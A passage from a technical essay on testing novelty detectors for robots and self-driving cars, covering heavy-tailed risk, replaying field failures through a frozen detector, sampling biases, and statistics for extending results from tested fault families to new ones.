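The last row follows from the chance that a kind of surprise never occurs during testing. If surprises occur independently at a steady rate, then

share of risk left = e^(−T/m)

where T is the number of test miles and m is the average number of miles between occurrences of one kind. In the first world the share is e^(−10), or 0.005%. In the second it is e^(−0.01), or 99%, so a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 successful fixes remove only 1% of the risk.

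Nobody has established which world is closer to real traffic, though the number of surprises that recur in the logs is some evidence. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. Better pedestrian tracking might remove hundreds, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But the school-bus case shows that a fix may not remove even the failure it was meant for.

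The heavy tail is also a reason to want a novelty detector, which doesn't need a separate fix for every kind of surprise. If a detector caught half of all surprises in time for the car to respond safely, the distance between dangerous surprises would double to two million miles in either world. In the second world, that would be a far larger gain than a billion miles of testing brought. But the detection rate for unforeseen surprises is unknown.

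### Tracking surprises in the field

Koopman and Wagner would let a company deploy a car before its safety is certain, as long as testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety and the company has a strong safety culture and commits to learning from the car's use. They call this a positive trust balance.

The learning depends on safety performance indicators, measurements tied to specific claims in the company's argument that the car is safe. These cover near misses as well as accidents. If the coffee arm's makers claim that it always detects a slipping pot, they could count slips without an alarm per 1,000 pours, including those where nothing spilled. They would investigate each one without waiting for someone to get burned.

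This works best when near misses are much more common than accidents. It also takes time, and the robots may still be operating in the meantime. Waymo found the first school-bus violation through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025, three days before the first related citation. It began installing the fix 44 days after that violation. The behaviour led to 12 citations in total and no collisions.

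### Replaying later failures through a frozen detector

Field records could also test a novelty detector directly, on conditions that no tester picked.

1. Freeze the detector on a set date, including its threshold.
2. Collect recordings of every known failure after that date, starting well before things went wrong, and a random sample of normal operation from the same period.
3. Decide for each failure how early an alarm would have had to come to be useful, without looking at the detector's scores.
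4. Run the recordings through the detector. Count the failures with an alarm in time and the false alarms in normal operation.

A recording shows what the robot did without the detector's help, so it is a fair test up to the first alarm. After that, engineers can only guess what would have happened. If a detector uses a policy's internal features, engineers must replay the recordings through the same version of the policy.

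None of the robot experiments described so far is a test of this kind, and Waymo's three recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones don't include one. The Cruise collision amounts to a single-case test, because a check already on the car responded to a later failure, but too late to prevent the dragging.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues at Bosch (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, looked for conditions that make a lidar system, which senses objects with laser light, miss things on the road. Two experts first listed the causes they expected, such as one object hiding another. The team put these into a statistical model and used recorded driving data to estimate how often each combination led to a miss.

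The experts then looked for results that the model made improbable. Suppose a new scene contains 20 objects, and the test marks a result as surprising if it falls among the rarest 5% in the earlier data. One surprising result is expected by chance. If there are more, the experts inspect the scene for a cause they left out of the model. In one scene, they noticed cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels. They can add a new cause to the model and check whether fewer scenes look surprising.

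This method can find conditions missing from the experts' list, but it doesn't measure an alarm's detection rate. It needs labels showing which objects were really there, and a car on the road doesn't have those.

### Biases in field records

A replay test can give a badly misleading detection rate if the recordings are a biased sample of failures. Suppose the coffee arm fails 100 times in a year and its detector catches 60 of the failures. The makers learn of all 60, because the arm stops and sends a report. Owners report only 10 of the 40 misses, the ones that made a mess. The apparent detection rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%.

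The bias is worse if the robot saves a recording only after an alarm. Reichenbächer and colleagues give an example of on-board monitoring under ISO 21448, a recorder that captures emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and safe stops the car makes by itself. If a car confidently drives past a closure sign, the recorder may capture nothing. If the robot saves only recordings that the old detector flagged, that detector will score 100% on them, and a new detector will look good mainly if it resembles the old one. The makers can reduce this bias by also saving recordings at random times. These recordings would also help with the guarantees based on unlabelled deployment data.

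Operators also keep their robots away from hazardous conditions. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. The precaution was sensible, but later records will contain fewer floods, so a drop in flood failures won't show that the cars handle water any better. Koopman and Wagner raise a similar concern about test programmes that collect mostly easy miles. Operators can at least record when and why they withdrew their robots, so that nobody mistakes reduced exposure for improved safety.

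People who know how a recording ends tend to find warning signs in it. In the Cruise case, one analyst might decide that an alarm was due 4.8 seconds before the impact, when the predicted paths pointed to a collision. Another might decide that it was due only when the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane. An alarm two seconds before the impact would be late by the first standard and early by the second. To limit hindsight bias, the makers can mix failures with normal recordings, cut each one off before the outcome, and ask reviewers to mark when they would have wanted an alarm.

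## How far results on tested families support a claim about new ones

Makers without field recordings to replay have to reason from the families they tested to those they didn't. Suppose the coffee arm's engineers hold out six families and run 50 trials of each, and the detector catches all 300. They can say with 95% confidence that it would miss at most 1% of further trials of the same six families in the same proportions. For a claim about a seventh family, each tested family counts as one result, so the engineers have only six.

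### Counting trials and counting families

If a detector misses a share q of cases, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| What the engineers count | n | Upper bound on the share missed |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 300 | 1.0% of trials |
| Trials of one family | 50 | 5.8% of that family's trials |
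| Families | 6 | 39% of families |

For the last row, the engineers score each family as a pass or a failure and treat the six as a random sample from a wider population. Six passes are compatible with a detector that fails on almost two in five families in that population. Running 5,000 trials of each family would lower the first bound to 0.01% but leave the last at 39%. To lower the last bound to 5%, the engineers would need to test 59 families with no failures, or 93 with one.

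Extra trials add little if trials of the same family nearly always turn out the same way. In the secret cart-pole test, the detector caught 100%, 100%, 3% and 1% of the four types of novelty. With equal numbers of trials, about 96% of the variance in those outcomes lies between types. Statisticians allow for this by converting the number of trials into an effective number:

effective number = trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

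Here m is the number of trials per family and ρ is the share of the variance between families. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.96, the engineers' 300 trials estimate the average over families about as precisely as six independent trials would. Even with ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to only 51 independent trials.

Psychologists have argued about the same mistake for half a century. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised language researchers for testing many people on a small set of words, then drawing conclusions about words in general. Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that, in extreme cases, tests that allow for chance in the choice of people or words, but not both, can produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

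In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments on how much longer people take to respond when a colour word clashes with the colour it is printed in. Each experiment had 20 new people and 200 trials per person, and the true average effect was always the same. When the analysis ignored differences between people, the 95% interval from any one experiment was so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell outside it. The intervals widened to a realistic size when the analysis allowed the effect to vary from person to person.

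According to Yarkoni, psychologists routinely allow for variation between people but rarely for variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites. A detector test also has several sources of variation. Within Lee and Har's moved-object family, PFD's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 between groups of tasks. A claim about new families on new tasks therefore needs a good number of both, and the analysis needs to cover them together. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which addresses the same problem in brain imaging, recommends a single model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples, because separate analyses don't keep false positives at the intended rate.

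### Predicting the result for one new family

Scoring each family as a pass or a failure loses information, since detection rates of 89% and 3% may both count as failures. A random-effects model uses the rates themselves. Medical researchers use such models to combine studies whose true results differ, and *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) discusses what the models can predict.

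For detectors, the model gives each family i its own true detection rate θᵢ, drawn from a wider population with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The rate that engineers measure is θᵢ plus sampling error. More trials reduce the sampling error but not τ, which reflects how much the true rates differ between families.

A confidence interval for μ covers the average over all families, and it narrows as engineers add families. A prediction interval covers the true rate for one new family, so it can never become narrower than the spread of the population. For k families, Higgins and colleagues propose

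estimated μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is also an estimate, SE is the standard error of the estimated mean, and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution has wider tails than the bell curve, to allow for the uncertainty in τ.

The confidence interval for an average and the prediction interval for a new case can support different conclusions. In 14 studies that Higgins and colleagues reanalysed, people with eating disorders had more trouble switching between tasks than other people. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference was 0.19 to 0.53, which is above zero, but the prediction interval for a new study was −0.01 to 0.74, which includes zero. Likewise, a detector can have a good average across the tested families and a prediction interval for a new family that includes useless performance.

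The lander results in OOD-RL-Bench provide an example, with AUROC in place of the detection rate. The highest scores for the nine faults were 0.999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.927, 0.919, 0.869, 0.697 and 0.636. Their mean is 0.893 and their standard deviation is 0.137. If the sampling error in each score is small enough to ignore, the formula simplifies and t has eight degrees of freedom:

0.893 ± 2.31 × 0.137 × √(1 + 1/9) = 0.893 ± 0.33

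The interval for a tenth fault runs from 0.56 to 1.23, or from 0.56 to 1 when capped at the maximum AUROC. With k − 2 degrees of freedom, it starts at 0.55. Based on these nine results, a tenth fault could therefore be almost undetectable or perfectly detectable. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrower, from 0.79 to 1.00.

### Why the lander interval is only a rough guide

The upper limit of 1.23 shows that the bell curve is a poor fit. Four of the nine scores sit just below 1 and the other five are spread far below them, but nine scores are too few to identify a better shape. Higgins and colleagues call the bell curve a strong assumption that researchers usually make without convincing evidence.

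The lower limit depends heavily on this choice. Intervals are commonly kept between 0 and 1 by converting each score x to ln(x / (1 − x)), calculating the interval on that scale and converting it back. For the lander, this moves the lower limit from 0.56 to 0.07. Higgins and colleagues also mention an interval that assumes no particular distribution shape and extends 4.47 standard deviations from the mean, but they consider it impractically wide. Here its lower limit would be 0.28, even if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

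A simpler calculation uses ranks. As with conformal thresholds, if the nine faults and a tenth are exchangeable, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring below 0.636, the lowest score so far. Engineers need 19 families to reduce this chance to 5%. That is fewer than the 59 in the earlier calculation because the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 families they might have drawn. If their set happened to leave out most of the hard families, the chance would be higher.

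Prediction intervals have the same weakness. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of sets of studies and checked how much of the true population each 95% interval covered. With five studies that differed widely, one method's intervals covered the intended 95% on average, but about 60% of them covered more than 99% and a few covered only 20% to 60%. In a case with seven studies, most other methods, including the one from Higgins and colleagues, averaged only 80% to 90%. A team that calculates a single interval can't tell how far its coverage is from 95%.

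The lander scores also overstate how well a detector would do on a new fault, because each comes from whichever of the eight detectors did best on that fault, and nobody can pick the best detector for a fault they haven't foreseen. The mean over all eight detectors is 0.69. PEDM has the highest mean, 0.874, and its interval starts somewhere between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on scores that Mittag and colleagues report only as part of an average. But choosing PEDM also relies on hindsight, since it ranked first on these same nine faults. Engineers who had seen only the three easiest sensor faults would choose the time-series detector, which has a mean of 0.839 and an interval that starts at about 0.35.

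Even the number of families is debatable. Mittag and colleagues sort the nine faults into seven families because three are versions of exaggerated movement. Averaging those three first raises the overall mean to 0.92 and the lower limit to 0.60. The prediction improves only because the hardest fault is averaged with two easier ones.

### Families that nobody drew at random

All these calculations treat the tested families as a random sample from the population of interest, but engineers choose families that their simulator supports, that they can stage safely, or that earlier papers used. No interval can correct for this, because the data behind it contain no information about the kinds of family that engineers systematically left out.

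On the lander, a prediction from tested faults to new ones could have been badly wrong. If Mittag and colleagues had tested only the four easiest faults, the mean would have been 0.998 and the prediction interval 0.995 to 1. The best scores for the other five faults, from 0.636 to 0.927, are all far below that interval. A team short of time might well have tested only the four easy faults, because they were all edits to finished recordings, which are simpler to program than changes to the physics.

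Choosing perturbation families for convenience can also make a test too hard. Danesh and Fern, for instance, left out easily detected faults that quickly made the policy crash, though such faults will also occur in real use. Unless engineers know which faults a test leaves out, they can't say whether the detection rate they measured is higher or lower than the rate in real use.

Higgins and colleagues face a similar objection in medicine, since researchers design each study in light of earlier ones rather than drawing it from a population. They answer that the model needs only exchangeability, the judgement that nobody could say in advance which studies will have larger effects. This is hard to accept for robot faults, because an engineer who understands the detector will expect a sensor stuck at zero to be easier to catch than delayed images. Higgins and colleagues allow for such knowledge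 by including known differences in the model. Engineers could therefore analyse separately the faults that leave each reading looking ordinary, but each group would then contain even fewer families.

The problem also affects the choice of detector. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) compared performance measures on 172 datasets in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* and concluded that measures based on known anomalies are uninformative if the anomalies met in deployment have different statistical properties. The exception is the volume of the region that a detector accepts as normal, which is measured without using anomalies. A smaller region leaves less room for anomalies of any kind to go unnoticed.

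However, this volume is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, such as camera images, and it doesn't reflect where anomalies occur. In one comparison at a 5% false alarm rate, choosing a detector by volume gave a detection rate about 16% below the best available, while choosing by AUROC on the right anomalies gave a rate only 1% below it.

Engineers can make their sample more defensible by listing possible conditions first, then choosing which to test at random. For example, they could collect 200 conditions from service reports, customers and outside experts, then draw 20 by lottery. The statistics from those 20 would then apply to the whole list, including conditions that are awkward to stage, provided that the engineers don't replace any awkward ones they draw with easier ones. The statistics wouldn't apply to conditions missing from the list.

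Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 also requires testing as a whole to cover the possible scenarios representatively. They argue that manufacturers need data from customers' cars to learn how often scenarios occur, because watching traffic from fixed points can't ensure a representative sample.

### Limits on the damage from untested kinds

Even without a random sample, engineers can calculate how much the untested kinds could matter. Let u be the share of real failures that come from untested kinds. If the detector catches 95% of failures from tested kinds, in the proportions in which they really occur, then

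overall rate = 0.95 × (1 − u) + u × (detection rate for untested kinds)

The last rate is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so the overall rate lies between 0.95(1 − u) and 0.95(1 − u) + u.

| Share from untested kinds, u | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 97.5% |

With u = 0.3, the detector might catch anything from two-thirds of real failures to nearly all of them. Even a perfect score on the tested kinds would raise the lowest possible rate only from 66.5% to 70%. To guarantee an overall rate of 90% at the current score, the makers would need to show that u is no more than about 5%.

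A second safeguard that can detect a failure without identifying its cause can raise the lower limit. If a check on whether the cup is filling properly caught at least half of the failures from untested kinds, the lower limit at u = 0.3 would be 81.5%. The makers would need separate evidence that the check catches that many, and it might raise the alarm only after coffee has reached the table.

### Estimating how often new kinds occur

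The bound is useful only if engineers have some idea of u, and a record of failures can provide one. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

To see why, we can treat each event in the record, in turn, as if it had come last. It would have been new only if no other event in the record was of its kind. The estimate is the share of events for which this is true.

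Suppose the coffee arm's makers have logged 50 failures.

| Kind of failure | Times in the log |
|---|---|
| Pot slips | 16 |
| Cup out of place | 11 |
| Steam on the camera | 8 |
| Delayed images | 5 |
| Lid left on the pot | 4 |
| Cracked handle, loose cable, shiny tray, power dip, sticky worktop, cat on the counter | 1 each |

Six kinds of failure occurred only once in the log of 50, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 6/50, or 12%. With so few events, a rough 95% interval is 3% to 21%. If the makers have since tested the detector on every kind in the log and it catches 95% of those failures, they can use 12% as an estimate of u. The overall detection rate then lies between about 84% and 96%. If u is 21%, the top of its interval, the rate could be as low as 75%.

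The estimate depends on how the makers define a kind. If they sort the log into only four kinds (problems with grip, objects, the camera's view and electronics), every kind occurs at least seven times and the estimate falls to 0%. If they split the 16 slips by cause (ten from a wet handle, five from a greasy one and one from an overfilled pot), the estimate rises to 14%. If they define kinds so narrowly that every failure is unique, it reaches 100%.

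A kind should be narrow enough that a detector's results on some of its members are a good guide to its results on the rest. Shuffled and delayed readings should therefore count as two kinds, because the time-series detector performs so differently on them. The makers should define the kinds before they count, since they could otherwise lower the estimate by merging kinds.

The method can also help distinguish Koopman's two imaginary worlds, each of which produces about 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles. With 100 common kinds of surprise, almost no kind would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 rare kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so the estimate would be 99%, the same as the share of risk that remains after engineers fix everything they saw.

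In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme proposed using the estimate for fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. He borrowed methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find, treating each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. If no input has caused a crash so far, a crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals any new species is an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

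A fuzzer can produce millions of inputs by the same process, whereas a robot's failures are few and its circumstances change. An estimate from home kitchens may not hold in cafés or after a software update. Reporting can also bias the estimate, because a common kind of failure that owners rarely report may appear in the log only once or not at all.

The estimate gives only how often new kinds occur, not how likely the detector is to catch them. For the coffee arm, it would be 12% whether the detector caught none of the new kinds or all of them.

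### What a test report should state

A single average leaves out details that affect how far a detector's results apply. Mittag and colleagues ask for a separate row for each combination of detector and fault, along with the number of runs, the fault's start time, the software versions and the method for calculating intervals. A report with claims about new families also needs to describe how the testers chose the tested ones. The examples are again for the coffee arm.

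| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the testers chose the families | Twelve drawn by lottery from a list of 80, compiled from service reports and suggestions by outside experts |
| When they fixed each family | Detector and threshold frozen on 3 March, families drawn on 10 March, severities set on 12 March, first scoring on 16 March |
| Result for each family, and the worst | 50 failed rollouts per family, with detection rates from 58% to 100%; the worst was delayed images, with 29 of 50 |
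| Severity | Image delays of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second, with results for each |
| False alarm rate | 16 of 400 normal pours (4%), a quarter of them in evening light |
| Population that the claim covers | Single conditions of the kinds on the list, in home kitchens, with this version of the policy |

The dates let readers check whether anyone could have adjusted the detector to suit the families, or picked families that suited the detector. If the team discarded a family because it caused no failures or was too hard to stage, they should report that too, since discarding families changes the sample.

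From these results, the makers could claim that the chance of a detection rate below 58% is at most 1 in 13 (8%) for another condition drawn from the same list and tested in the same way. They could not give a figure for conditions missing from the list without separate evidence about how often those occur and how many the detector catches.
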